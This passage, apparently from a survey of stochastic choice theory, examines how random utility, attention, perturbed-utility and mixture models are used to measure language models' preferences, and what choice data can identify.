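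Buchanan and Foster then tried to give Llama 3.1 8B a chosen risk attitude. They calculated the logit gap that a given β would imply for each training menu, and adjusted the model's weights to bring its gaps closer to the calculated ones. They trained one version towards a β of 0.0001, which is almost risk neutral, and another towards 0.0045. On menus not used in training, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. The paper reports that both target values lie within the 95 per cent confidence intervals, but its own standard errors put them just outside. The differences between the estimates and the targets are too small to matter for most portfolio choices.

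Training for the risk attitude alone did not make the preferences stable across menus. An earlier pair of models reached nearly the same values of β, but their IIA scores were 0.355 for the almost risk-neutral version and 0.587 for the more risk-averse one. The researchers therefore added penalties for changing the answer when portfolios swapped labels, favouring one of two identical portfolios, or changing the odds between the original two when a worse third option appeared. These penalties raised the IIA scores to 0.948 and 0.800, and both versions then split almost evenly between identical portfolios. The more risk-averse version became slightly less transitive, with cycles in 5 of 120 sets of three portfolios.

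## One noisy ordering or several orderings in one model

A single number like β can summarise a model's preferences only when the options share measurable attributes, such as return and risk. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for one ordering over outcomes that have almost nothing in common. Their 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They showed pairs of outcomes to 23 language models, asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and allowed only A or B as an answer.

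### Fitting one noisy scale

In most experiments the researchers sent each prompt ten times at temperature 1, then did the same with the outcomes in the opposite order. They used the share of the 20 answers that favoured an outcome as its estimated choice probability. Asking about all 124,750 possible pairs would have been expensive, so they fitted their model to a random first batch and then added pairs in rounds. In each round they prioritised pairs whose outcomes had close fitted utilities and few comparisons so far.

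They used a Thurstone model in which every outcome has its own mean utility μ and its own noise variance σ²:

p(a, {a, b}) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ²(a) + σ²(b))).

Mazeika and colleagues then measured the share of pairs left out of the fit in which the language model more often chose the outcome with the higher mean utility. This accuracy rose steadily with the model's general capability. Cycles also became rarer, falling below 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest models, whereas coin tosses would produce cycles in 25 per cent. They concluded that coherent value systems emerge as language models grow.

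Held-out accuracy is a weak test of the noise, however, because a 51 to 49 split counts the same as a 99 to 1 split. Suppose a model draws one ordering 70 per cent of the time and the exact reverse 30 per cent of the time. The first ordering would predict the more common choice in every pair, giving 100 per cent accuracy, even though 30 per cent of the model's answers would be inconsistent with it.

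### Forced choices and their critics

Some models picked the same letter even when the two outcomes were swapped. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered A in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues infer that a model expresses indifference by always answering A. Averaging over the two orders turns these answers into an even split, and it also improved held-out accuracy across a wide range of models.

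The same pattern would arise if the option listed first got a fixed bonus that decided the answer whenever the two utilities were close. An even split would then hide real preferences. If GPT-4o also answered A in both orders at $2,500 and at $3,500 (invented amounts), averaging the two orders would class it as indifferent between the car and either sum, although it would presumably prefer $3,500 to $2,500.

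The most disputed results were exchange rates between lives. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country,

U(N) = a ln N + b,

and found the numbers at which two countries' utilities were equal. By this measure GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The logarithm makes such ratios sensitive. If two countries have the same slope a, a ratio of ten needs a utility gap of only 2.3a, the same as the gap between saving one person and saving ten from the same country.

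In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the same countries on two rating scales. Its answers on a four-point scale, which forced it to lean one way, produced a hierarchy of countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair. Khan and colleagues take this as evidence that the forced format creates the preferences it appears to measure.

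But one fixed ordering could produce both results if "no preference" counts as an option. A model might rank neutrality first, saving people in one country second, and saving people in the other country third. The forced choice would then reveal a real ranking of the last two options, but it would still poorly predict what GPT-4o does when it can treat the countries equally.

Another critic objected that asking about the "implied state of the world" could lead the model to consider what a piece of news implies as well as whether a life matters. For instance, news that an American has recovered from malaria suggests an outbreak in the United States, while the same news from Nigeria is unsurprising. When this critic rewrote the prompt so that the model clearly had to choose one group over the other, the gaps between countries shrank sharply. The paper's first author replied that the actual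 prompts mentioned only terminal illness, which is common everywhere, but also reported that exchange rates moved much closer to one when models reasoned before answering.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested other changes to the prompt and found that, for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, fitted utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, different option labels and several phrasings of the question. But the outcomes ranged from kayaks to asteroid strikes, so these correlations depend mostly on the large differences in utility. They can stay high even when the order of similar outcomes changes, and exchange rates between countries depend on comparisons of similar outcomes.

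### A test for a single scale

Chawla and colleagues doubt that the variation is noise around one ordering. They asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. In the two factual tasks, the models chose the US city with more people or the isotope with the longer half-life. In the other two, they chose the funnier joke or, in dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment, which of two people a runaway car should kill.

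They first tested strong stochastic transitivity, which every single-scale model satisfies. If the condition requires a to beat c in at least 80 per cent of answers and a does so in only 70 per cent, the deficit is ten percentage points. Sampling error produces some deficits even when the condition holds, so they estimated how large the average deficit should be:

1. Give each item its average win rate against all the others.
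2. Fit the best curve that links the gap between two items' averages to the probability that one beats the other. The curve may have any shape but may never fall as the gap widens.
3. Simulate 1,000 data sets from that curve, with as many comparisons as the real one, and calculate the average deficit in each.
4. Compare the observed deficit with the simulated ones.

The observed deficit was above the curve in every reported combination of model and task, even when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed. The typical excess ranged from 0.02 percentage points, for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, to 9.2 points, for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. The smallest excesses deserve little weight because gaps between average win rates only approximate gaps between scores, and Chawla and colleagues justify the approximation for scores that are close together. If a model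 is nearly certain about most pairs of cities, its scores are far apart.

This tests only single-scale random utility models, although the paper describes it as a test of all random utility models. Even the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted can violate strong transitivity, because its outcomes have unequal variances. Suppose a, b and c have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and the standard deviation of the noise is 3 for a and 0.5 for the other two. Then b beats c 92 per cent of the time, but a beats c only 74 per cent.

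Their Thurstone model cannot produce a cycle in the more likely choices, since the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half its comparisons. Chawla and colleagues give one such cycle, in which GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The average deficit does not distinguish such cycles from milder failures, so the test does not show how often one noisy ordering with unequal variances would also fail.

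### A mixture of orderings

In place of a single scale, Chawla and colleagues propose a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models. For each answer the language model acts as if it first drew component k with probability π(k), then either tossed a coin, with probability α(k), or chose by that component's scores v(k, ·):

p(a, {a, b}) = Σ π(k) × [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) / (1 + exp(v(k, b) − v(k, a)))].

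The coin toss allows for models that decline to judge and say they are picking at random.

A mixture of random utility models is itself a random utility model. If this mixture describes language models better than one set of scores does, that is evidence for the broad kind of random utility over the narrow kind, not evidence against random utility.

Chawla and colleagues compared the two models by hiding a fifth of the pairs, fitting both models to the rest and predicting the hidden pairs, repeating this until every pair had been hidden once. A five-component mixture has about 250 adjustable parameters, against 49 for a standard Bradley-Terry model, but parameters that only fit noise do not improve predictions for hidden pairs. The mixture matched or beat the single model in most cases. The gains were largest for half-lives and the moral dilemmas, and small or absent for city populations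 and jokes.

They also estimated how many components each model used by taking the exponential of the entropy of the weights. By this measure, two equal components count as 2, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 count as 1.38. The table lists some of these estimates alongside the excess deficit from the transitivity test.

| Model and task | Effective components | Excess deficit, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
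| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 1.00 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B, moral dilemmas | 1.00 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B, city populations | 1.00 | 2.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, moral dilemmas | 3.86 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, half-lives | 4.08 | 2.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B, city populations | 4.86 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, moral dilemmas | 4.89 | 7.8 |

If several orderings caused the failures of transitivity, combinations of model and task with only one fitted component should pass the test. Eight of the 28 combinations have one component, and all eight fail. In the published results, their excess deficit averages 3.3 points, compared with 4.1 for the others. A single component always satisfies strong transitivity, so the fitted mixture does not explain these eight failures.

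### Values, errors or effects of the method

The case for reading components as values is strongest in the moral dilemmas. Gemma 4 31B has a single component, which favours sparing children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals. When Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to human answers, the largest component, with 59 per cent of the weight, was similar. A second, with 26 per cent, favoured sparing doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. But the human answers came from many people, so the components may reflect disagreement among those people. The components of Gemma 3 12B matched neither human pattern and had no clear moral interpretation.

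City populations have a correct order, so several components in a model's ranking of them cannot be several systems of value. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver 41st among the 50 cities in its main component and third in two others, which together have 41 per cent of the weight. Denver is the 19th largest US city. Chawla and colleagues call these persistent errors about particular items structured confusion. A reasoning model might produce different population figures for Denver on different runs, and its answers would then look like draws from several orderings.

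The highest component count for cities, 4.86 for OLMo 3 7B, may not even describe that model's errors well, because it is close to the cap of five and the method recovered five components less accurately than one in simulations. The paper attributes the small predictive gains on cities and jokes to data with nearly one component, but it estimates more than two components for four of the seven models on cities. Because these extra components barely improve prediction, they are weak evidence of extra orderings.

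Some of the mixture's components may come from differences between prompts. Chawla and colleagues controlled for wording and order in the transitivity test, but pooled all four wordings and both orders when they fitted the mixture. Two of the wordings for jokes included an instruction to act as a professional comedian. A model with one ordering as a comedian and another without the role would appear to have two components, even if it never switched orderings under a fixed prompt.

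The labels could also make choices intransitive. The published algorithm draws two random letters for each pair of items and keeps them for every wording and both orders. Suppose a model has no preference among three jokes, but a bias toward certain letters splits its choices 60 to 40 in each pair. In one case out of four, the favored jokes will form a cycle, and holding the wording and order fixed will not remove it. However, random letters cannot explain the gains in held-out prediction, because the letters on one pair carry no information about another. Those gains are therefore better evidence for several orderings than the transitivity test is. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that correlated noise could look like a mixture and that no evidence outside the choice data yet confirms the components.

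### Whether fitted utilities predict conduct

Whether a model has one ordering or several, they matter more if they guide what it does outside the questionnaire. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained linear classifiers that could predict the fitted utilities from a large model's internal activations. Both results connect the utilities to something beyond the model's choices between A and B. However, the open questions were still hypothetical, and a value that researchers can read from the activations need not influence later behaviour.

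Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026). They fitted Thurstone utilities for seven models in four domains: political policies, and saving lives grouped by religion, by nationality and by animal species. Held-out accuracy averaged 0.944, partly because some comparisons were easy to predict, since nearly every model preferred saving more members of a group to saving fewer.

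Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Three other language models judged the entries without seeing the promise.

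| Comparison | Win rate of the first version, ties excluded | Clear improvements, of 28 model-task combinations |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Explicit plea for effort against none | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

The judges declared a tie in more than half of the utility comparisons, so even the 51.2 per cent figure overstates how often the outcome could have mattered. Wider utility gaps did not help, nor did letting the models reason before writing essays. Pleading with the models for effort did help, so they were not already writing as well as they could.

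The content of the promise mattered only when winning would fund something plainly harmful. Those entries won 40.5 per cent of the time against entries written with no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so this effect may come from safety training rather than the fitted ranking. Their study leaves open whether utilities guide decisions that lead directly to an outcome, because utilities could affect essay quality only if the model connected its effort with the prize.

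Other evidence on that point is mixed. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' donation advice and refusals were in line with their preferences, but that preferences had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that how persistently models work on a task that leads to a donation depends on who receives the donation. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to direct questions and used them to predict play in the last round of economic games, where no later move could affect the decision. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would earn.

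### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Fitted utilities can also fail within a questionnaire when the form of the question changes. In the 1970s, psychologists found that people often choose a gamble with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, yet set a higher selling price for the second. A 25,920-query experiment tested for this preference reversal in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. Each model had to choose between two gambles and, in separate queries, set a selling price for each one.

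Let c be the probability of choosing the safer gamble and v the probability of pricing it higher. If choices and prices are paired at random, the classic reversal, choosing the safer gamble but pricing the other higher, has probability c(1 − v), and the opposite reversal has probability (1 − c)v. At the lowest reasoning settings these rates averaged 38.9 and 9.5 per cent. The first rate minus the second is c − v, so the models chose the safer gamble about 29 percentage points more often than they priced it higher. At the highest settings the gap was still about 20 points. The models rarely contradicted themselves when one gamble was plainly better.

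Random noise alone cannot explain this gap in a single-scale model. If the price rises with the score plus its noise, c should equal v. Pricing the gambles in separate queries makes no difference, because the noise terms are already independent.

Broader random utility models allow more patterns of choices and prices, since one draw can raise or lower both prices together. Suppose a model draws one of three pairs of prices with equal probability, with the safer gamble's price first: $3 and $2, $5 and $4, or $1 and $6. It chooses the safer gamble two thirds of the time. But when separate queries set the two prices, each price comes from its own draw, and the riskier gamble gets the higher price two thirds of the time. The result is a preference reversal, even though the preferences in each draw are consistent.

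Random variation in risk attitude would not produce much of this effect, because it should hardly change the price of a gamble that is nearly certain to pay. The older explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while pricing draws attention to the size of the prize. If so, the distribution over utilities changes with the question. Asking for both prices in one query would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

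## Choices that no distribution over orderings can explain

In a random utility model, preferences can change between choices, but adding an option can never make an existing one more likely to be chosen. When people choose, this sometimes happens. Take the earlier example of a language model that picks portfolio A over B in 70 per cent of runs. A has an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, while B has an expected return of 12 per cent and a standard deviation of 20 per cent. A third portfolio, C, serves as a decoy, with an expected return of 4 per cent and a standard deviation of 12 per cent. C is worse than A in both respects but less risky than B. Suppose that, with C added, the language model picks A in 78 per cent of runs, B in 20 per cent and C in 2 per cent (invented figures).

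A's share has risen from 0.70 to 0.78, which violates regularity. To fit both menus, a random utility model would have to give the ordering C, A, B a probability of −0.08.

An agent could behave this way if it judged each option by its rank on each attribute among the options on the menu. With only A and B on the menu, A is first on risk and second on return, while B is second on risk and first on return. Adding C pushes B to third on risk and leaves A's ranks unchanged. An agent that adds up ranks would be indifferent at first and favour A once C is added. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) uses changes in rank to reproduce the decoy effect without changing which attributes the agent attends to.

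AI systems do not always respond to decoys like this. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested Jev, an AI model that picks from a list of options, on tasks such as labelling banking queries. The experimenters added a label that resembled a wrong answer, B. The new label took probability from B and raised the odds of the correct answer against B by about 10 per cent, whereas a decoy effect would have made Jev more likely to pick B. Random utility models allow this, just as they allow a blue bus to take passengers from a red one. But a label that resembles B need not be plainly worse than B, so the result does not show how Jev would respond to an inferior product in a shop.

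### Overlooked options

Models of limited consideration assume that an agent chooses the best option it notices, which may not be the best on the menu:

p(a, M) = Σ m(D, M) × f(a, D).

The sum is over the subsets D of the menu M. Here m(D, M) is the probability that the agent considers exactly the options in D, and f(a, D) is the total probability of the orderings that rank a highest in D. If the agent considers none of the options, it takes a default, such as buying nothing.

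This formula fits any data unless something restricts how attention changes with the menu, because the agent could consider only option a exactly as often as it chooses a. The simplest restriction is that the agent notices each option independently, with a fixed probability. The restricted model is still a random utility model. Overlooking an option has the same effect as ranking it below the default, so a random set of overlooked options amounts to a random ordering.

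Logit attention gives every set of options a fixed weight w(D) instead:

m(D, M) = w(D) / Σ w(E),

where the sum runs over all subsets E of M, including the empty one. This version permits decoy effects. Suppose the sets {A}, {B} and {A, C} each have weight 1, the others have almost none, and A is better than C. From the menu {A, B}, the agent picks A half the time. Adding C makes the set {A, C} available and raises A's share to two thirds. Logit attention still forbids the default from gaining share as the menu grows, because every added option adds terms to the sum and so lowers the chance of considering nothing.

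Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues tested these models online in *Does Random Consideration Explain Behavior when Choice is Hard?* (2018). The 2,135 participants made 12,297 choices between lotteries. The experiment covered every possible menu, each with a default that was worse than the alternatives. To understand the options, participants had to solve a small task, which had three levels of difficulty.

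The default makes the test possible because, under logit attention, the researchers could infer the weights w(D) from how often people took the default from each menu. They could then work out what people would have chosen with full attention and apply the Kitamura-Stoye test to those choices. In the table, a model passes if the data do not reject it. Both attention models allow tastes to vary.

| Cost of considering options | Random utility | Independent attention | Logit attention | Estimated share choosing badly through inattention |
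|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Passes | Passes | Passes | 24.1% |
| Medium | Fails | Fails | Passes | 17.3% |
| Low | Passes | Fails | Passes | 3.8% |

With all three levels combined, the data rejected random utility but not logit attention. Decoy effects appeared only at the medium cost.

The random utility model passed the test at the high cost, where inattention affected choices most. The orderings in a well-fitting random utility model may therefore partly reflect what people overlooked. Aguiar and colleagues found evidence of this. Fitting the model required different distributions of orderings at the high and low costs, although the lotteries were the same. With logit attention, a single distribution of tastes was consistent with choices at all three cost levels.

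Logit attention is flexible, so its success is weaker evidence than the failure of random utility. It also assumes that attention is unrelated to taste, whereas people who like risk may look for the largest prizes first. *A Random Attention and Utility Model* (2021) drops that assumption and still finds restrictions that data could violate. In *Random Attention Span*, Wei (2024) presents another model that lets attention depend on taste. Wei fitted it to lottery data from the same experimenters and obtained a broadly similar distribution of preferences.

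A language model receives the whole menu as input but might still ignore part of it. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 shopping trials. For 14 of the models, a higher rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 30 to 80 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano responded only weakly to ratings, and their choices depended strongly on the order of the products.

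Those two models may have ignored some positions, or they may have given others a large bonus. Placing a far better product in a neglected position would help distinguish these explanations, because a big enough advantage can outweigh a bonus but cannot help a product that the model ignores. In Buchanan and Foster's comparisons, the seven open models never chose by position when one portfolio was plainly better, which suggests a bonus, at least for those models on menus of two.

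### Choice overload

In a 2000 study, about 12 per cent of shoppers bought jam when a supermarket table displayed six kinds, and 2 per cent did when it displayed 24. If the two groups of shoppers had similar tastes, neither random utility nor logit attention can explain this drop. Later studies had mixed results, and one review of them put the average effect of offering more options at zero.

Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, argue that the usual test misses many cases. It detects overload only when people choose the default more often from a larger menu, although a larger menu should make them choose it less, since they are more likely to find something they like. Suppose 20 per cent of people choose the alternative when only one of a, b and c is offered with the default, and 40 per cent choose an alternative when any two are offered. Then nobody prefers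 more than one alternative to the default, so 60 per cent should choose an alternative when all three are offered. If only 50 per cent do, some people are choosing the default despite preferring an alternative. The usual test would miss this because 50 per cent is still more than the 40 per cent who choose an alternative when two are offered.

Dean and colleagues asked 1,833 people to make ten choices each between a default of $3.50 and amounts of money written as sums in words. One menu had twelve alternatives to the default, and the other 78 had one or two. On average, people took the default less often from the large menu than from the small ones, so the usual comparison would have found no overload. But they took it more often from the large menu than from the small menus where it was least popular, and chance could not explain the difference. The researchers could also reject random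 utility without the large menu, because people chose the default from menus with two alternatives more often than their choices from menus with one implied.

Aguiar and colleagues found no overload in their own data, so the effect may depend on the task. Where it occurs, inattention is a poor explanation, because an overloaded person could ignore the extra options. Dean and colleagues suggest looking instead at regret, avoidance of decisions, or what people infer from the menu. An experimenter could test a language model for overload by including "none of these" on every menu and checking whether the model chooses it more often as the menu grows.

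### Fixed tastes, varying information

Presumably everyone in that experiment preferred more money to less, so differences in taste can hardly explain why their choices varied. Their arithmetic is a likelier cause. Learning models describe agents of this kind, whose tastes stay fixed while their information changes:

p(a, M) = Σ q(s, M) × [1 if a has the highest expected utility in M given s, otherwise 0].

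Here q(s, M) is the probability that the agent receives information s before choosing from M. If this probability is the same for every menu, the model is a random utility model, because each piece of information determines a ranking of the options by expected utility. If the agent decides what to learn after seeing the menu, its choices can violate regularity.

For example, suppose the economy is equally likely to grow or shrink, and a forecast that reveals which will happen costs $2. Option a pays $5 for certain. Option b pays $8 if the economy grows and nothing otherwise, which is $4 on average. Choosing from {a, b}, an agent that cares only about average payoff would earn $6.50 with the forecast, or $4.50 after paying for it, so it skips the forecast and always takes a. Now add option c, which pays $12 if the economy shrinks and loses $20 if it grows. The agent now buys the forecast,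 then picks b if the economy will grow and c if it will shrink. Adding c has raised the share of b from zero to a half, although the agent's tastes have not changed.

Testing such a model properly requires knowing the true payoffs. If an agent could have earned more on average by choosing *a* every time it chose *b*, it was not making the best use of its information.

When a language model reasons before answering, each sampled text can serve as s, and the menu affects which texts the model writes. If DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver inconsistently because it recalled different population figures on different runs, putting the correct figures in the prompt should remove most of the variation. Adding facts would probably not remove variation that comes from differences in taste, such as over jokes or moral dilemmas.

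### A reward for spreading choices

An agent might also randomise on purpose. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study an agent that selects its choice probabilities to maximise

Σ [u(a) p(a) − c(p(a))],

where the sum runs over the menu. The first term is expected utility. The slope of the cost c increases with p(a), so each further increase in an option's probability is worth less to the agent than the one before. This rewards the agent for spreading its choices. At the best probabilities, c′(p(a, M)) = u(a) + λ(M), where c′ is the slope of the cost and λ(M) is a number that depends only on the menu.

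The model therefore assigns one number to each option and one to each menu, which makes it easy to refute. If the agent chooses a more often than b from one menu, it must do so from every menu that contains both. If it chooses a less often from one menu than from another, it must also choose b less often. The general test, acyclicity, extends these comparisons to longer chains and also requires the ranking of options to agree with the ranking of menus.

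Perturbed utility obeys regularity, so it cannot explain decoy effects. It also fails in the two-bus example, because if the car and the red bus are equally likely to be chosen when they are the only options, they must stay equally likely when the blue bus is added. If the cost function could differ between menus, portfolio A could rise from 70 to 78 per cent, but a decoy still could not make the less popular option the more popular one.

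With three options, every perturbed utility model is a random utility model, because regularity is then sufficient for random utility. With four, some are not. In an example from Fudenberg and colleagues, the cost of choosing an option with probability p is −ln p, and the utilities of w, x, y and z are −1, 3, 0 and 0. The agent picks w with probability 0.191 from {w, x}, 0.177 when either y or z is added, and 0.161 when both are. The Block-Marschak polynomial, which random utility requires to be nonnegative, is 0.191 − 0.177 − 0.177 + 0.161 = −0.002. A researcher would need roughly half a million answers per menu to distinguish a gap that small from chance. Conversely, some random utility models are not perturbed utility models, because they allow cycles in which a is chosen over b more often than not, b over c, and c over a. Perturbed utility forbids such cycles.

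One perturbed utility model is already common in machine learning. In entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, developers train an agent to maximise its expected reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, which keeps it exploring. For a single choice, the cost is c(p) = τ p ln p, and the solution takes three steps:

1. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one option to another gains nothing, so u(a) − τ(ln p(a) + 1) equals the same constant k for every option.
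2. Rearranging gives p(a) = exp(u(a)/τ) × exp(−1 − k/τ).
3. The second factor is the same for every option and the probabilities add up to one, so p(a) = exp(u(a)/τ) / Σ exp(u(b)/τ).

This is the softmax, and its temperature is the weight on the bonus. RLHF usually includes a related penalty for moving away from a reference model. If that model chooses a with probability p₀(a), the same steps give probabilities proportional to p₀(a) exp(u(a)/τ).

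An agent with random tastes and Gumbel noise follows the same softmax rule, so choice frequencies cannot show whether its tastes vary or it spreads its choices deliberately, but other evidence can. Fudenberg and colleagues cite experiments in which most people gave different answers to the same question several times in a row, despite knowing it was being repeated. In one of them, 29 per cent of people paid to have a coin decide. With a language model, an experimenter could ask for two choices from the same menu in one reply. If each choice has a 70 per cent chance of being A, two independent choices would differ 42 per cent of the time. The choices might differ more often if the model was spreading them deliberately, and would never differ if it kept the same ordering for the whole reply.

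### Options that are hard to compare

In the moderate utility model, which explained the child's choice between a bicycle and a pony, choices vary because options can be hard to compare. The probability of choosing one option over another rises with the difference in their utilities divided by d, the measure of how different the options are. He and Natenzon illustrate this with an experiment in which prison inmates in Michigan tried to pick the larger of two rectangles. They were right 85 per cent of the time when the shapes were similar and 67 per cent when the shapes differed more, although the difference in area was the same.

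The model covers only choices between two options, so it makes no predictions about decoys. A violation of moderate transitivity would refute it. If some pairs of jokes or dilemmas are harder to compare than others, it could explain some of the failures of strong transitivity that Chawla and colleagues attribute to several orderings in one language model. It can't explain the cycle they report in GPT-OSS 20B's moral choices.

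### The price of a more general model

Moderate utility gains this flexibility while still ruling out many patterns of choice. With three options, weak transitivity allows the three pairwise probabilities to fall in any of six orders of size, moderate transitivity allows four, and strong transitivity allows two. With five options, moderate transitivity allows fewer than one in 17 of the orders that weak transitivity allows. Moderate utility's restrictions depend on d behaving like a distance. If d could take any positive value for each pair, the formula would fit almost any choices that satisfy weak transitivity.

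Logit attention restricts choices much less. With five options and a default, a complete record of choices contains 80 independent probabilities. The model has 31 free attention weights, and the choices people would make with full attention supply another 49 numbers. Because the model has as many adjustable numbers as the record has probabilities, a record can refute it only if a weight turns out negative or the reconstructed full-attention choices violate random utility. Perturbed utility has no testable content if the cost may depend on both the option and the menu.

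Incomplete data make flexible models look even better. Aguiar and colleagues warn that a model of limited consideration may fit the observed menus but fail when more menus are added. Perturbed utility avoids this problem because any observed choices that pass its test can be extended to the missing menus.

A fairer comparison would fit each model to some menus and score its predictions for the rest. The watch experiment that rejected random utility for GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash would suit this well because it covers every pair and triple of watches and thousands of larger menus. But it had no default option, so the method Aguiar and colleagues used to recover attention would not work on it.

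## What choice data can and cannot reveal about preferences

A model that correctly predicts the choices from every menu may still not determine the agent's preferences, because different preferences can produce the same choice probabilities. A model is identified if perfect data, meaning the exact choice probabilities for every menu, are compatible with only one set of parameter values. Collecting more answers reduces sampling error, but it cannot determine the parameters of a model that is not identified.

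### Scores and the size of the noise

Give the Gumbel noise in a logit model a scale s, so that

p(a, {a, b}) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v(a) − v(b))/s)).

Adding the same number to every score leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, and so does multiplying every score and the noise scale s by the same number. An agent that picks A over B 70 per cent of the time could have a score gap of 0.85 and a noise scale of 1, or a gap of 8.5 and a noise scale of 10. A weak preference with little noise therefore looks the same in choice data as a strong preference with a lot of noise. Researchers usually set s to 1 by convention.

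Ratios of score gaps do not depend on the convention. If the agent also picks B over C 84.5 per cent of the time, the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B, whatever s is. This is why Buchanan and Foster can compare risk aversion across language models. Their β is the weight on risk divided by the weight on return, so the noise scale cancels. Gemma 4's logits respond far more strongly to returns than Llama 3.1 8B's, which could mean that Gemma 4 values money more or that its choices are less noisy.

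When options have prices, a researcher can measure both the scores and the noise in dollars, which fixes the scale for one agent. Comparing strength of preference between two agents still requires assuming that a dollar matters equally to both.

### Fishburn's example

A general random utility model has no scores, so it has no scale to settle, but with four or more options it has a different problem. In 1998 Peter Fishburn published an example with two distributions over orderings:

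| | Orderings, each with probability one half |
|---|---|
| Mix 1 | a-b-c-d and b-a-d-c |
| Mix 2 | a-b-d-c and b-a-c-d |

Every ordering in the table puts a and b above c and d. Under either mix, an agent choosing from a menu that contains both a and b picks each half the time. If the menu contains only one of them, the agent always picks it. The only other menu with more than one option is {c, d}, from which the agent picks each option half the time. The two mixes therefore give the same choice probabilities on every menu, although they have no ordering in common.

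Mix 1 and Mix 2 differ in how they pair the ranking of the top two options, a and b, with the ranking of the bottom two, c and d. An agent that currently ranks a above b also ranks c above d under Mix 1, but d above c under Mix 2. Each choice reveals only the best option on one menu, so choice frequencies cannot show which top ranking goes with which bottom ranking.

Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, shows where the problem arises in the network from Fiorini's proof. Half of the flow enters the set {c, d} after a and then b are removed, and the other half enters after b and then a are removed. Half then leaves through c and half through d. The data determine how much flows along each line, but not which incoming half continues along which outgoing line.

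The resulting uncertainty can be large. Caradonna and Turansick (2026), in *Identification in Stochastic Choice*, imagine voters choosing among regional rail (a), buses and subways (b), congestion charges (c) and bike lanes (d). Polls on every menu are consistent with this population:

| Ordering | Share in one population that fits | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| a-b-c-d | 25% | 0 to 37.5% |
| b-a-d-c | 25% | 0 to 37.5% |
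| a-b-d-c (suburban commuters) | 37.5% | 25 to 62.5% |
| b-a-c-d | 12.5% | 0 to 37.5% |

Moving equal shares from the top two rows to the bottom two, or vice versa, doesn't change any poll result, so suburban commuters could make up a quarter or five eighths of the voters.

A swap takes two orderings that agree on which options fill the top places and exchanges their lower parts. Caradonna and Turansick prove that a sequence of such swaps connects any two distributions with identical choice probabilities. Their earlier paper, *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model* (2024), gives an example with six options that requires two swaps. Because the possible swaps depend only on the number of options, a researcher can list them in advance and use linear programming to find the smallest and largest share that any ordering could have.

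The problem also affects the mixtures that Chawla and colleagues fitted to language models. Each component is a complete list of scores, so it links preferences among the top items to preferences among the bottom ones. But if the scores of a and b are far above those of c and d in every component, mixtures built like Mix 1 and Mix 2 predict almost the same answers for all pairs, so good predictions for hidden pairs would not show that a component's complete list is right.

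The difference between Mix 1 and Mix 2 doesn't matter for predicting single choices, but it does matter to someone who must make several choices at once on the agent's behalf. Suppose an assistant picks a from {a, b} and c from {c, d}. Under Mix 1, both picks are right half the time and both are wrong the other half, while under Mix 2 exactly one is always right.

### When the distribution is unique

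With three options or fewer, the choice probabilities always determine the distribution over orderings. With four or more, Turansick proves that the distribution is unique exactly when it doesn't give positive probability to both orderings in a pair like the one in Mix 1, which share a top group but disagree about the order both within that group and below it. The choice probabilities determine which orderings the agent ever uses only when they also determine the full distribution.

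A logit model with four or more options gives every ordering some probability, so it never meets Turansick's condition for uniqueness. Gumbel noise generates one distribution over orderings, but many others produce the same choice probabilities. The model's scores are still unique once we fix the noise scale and set one score to zero.

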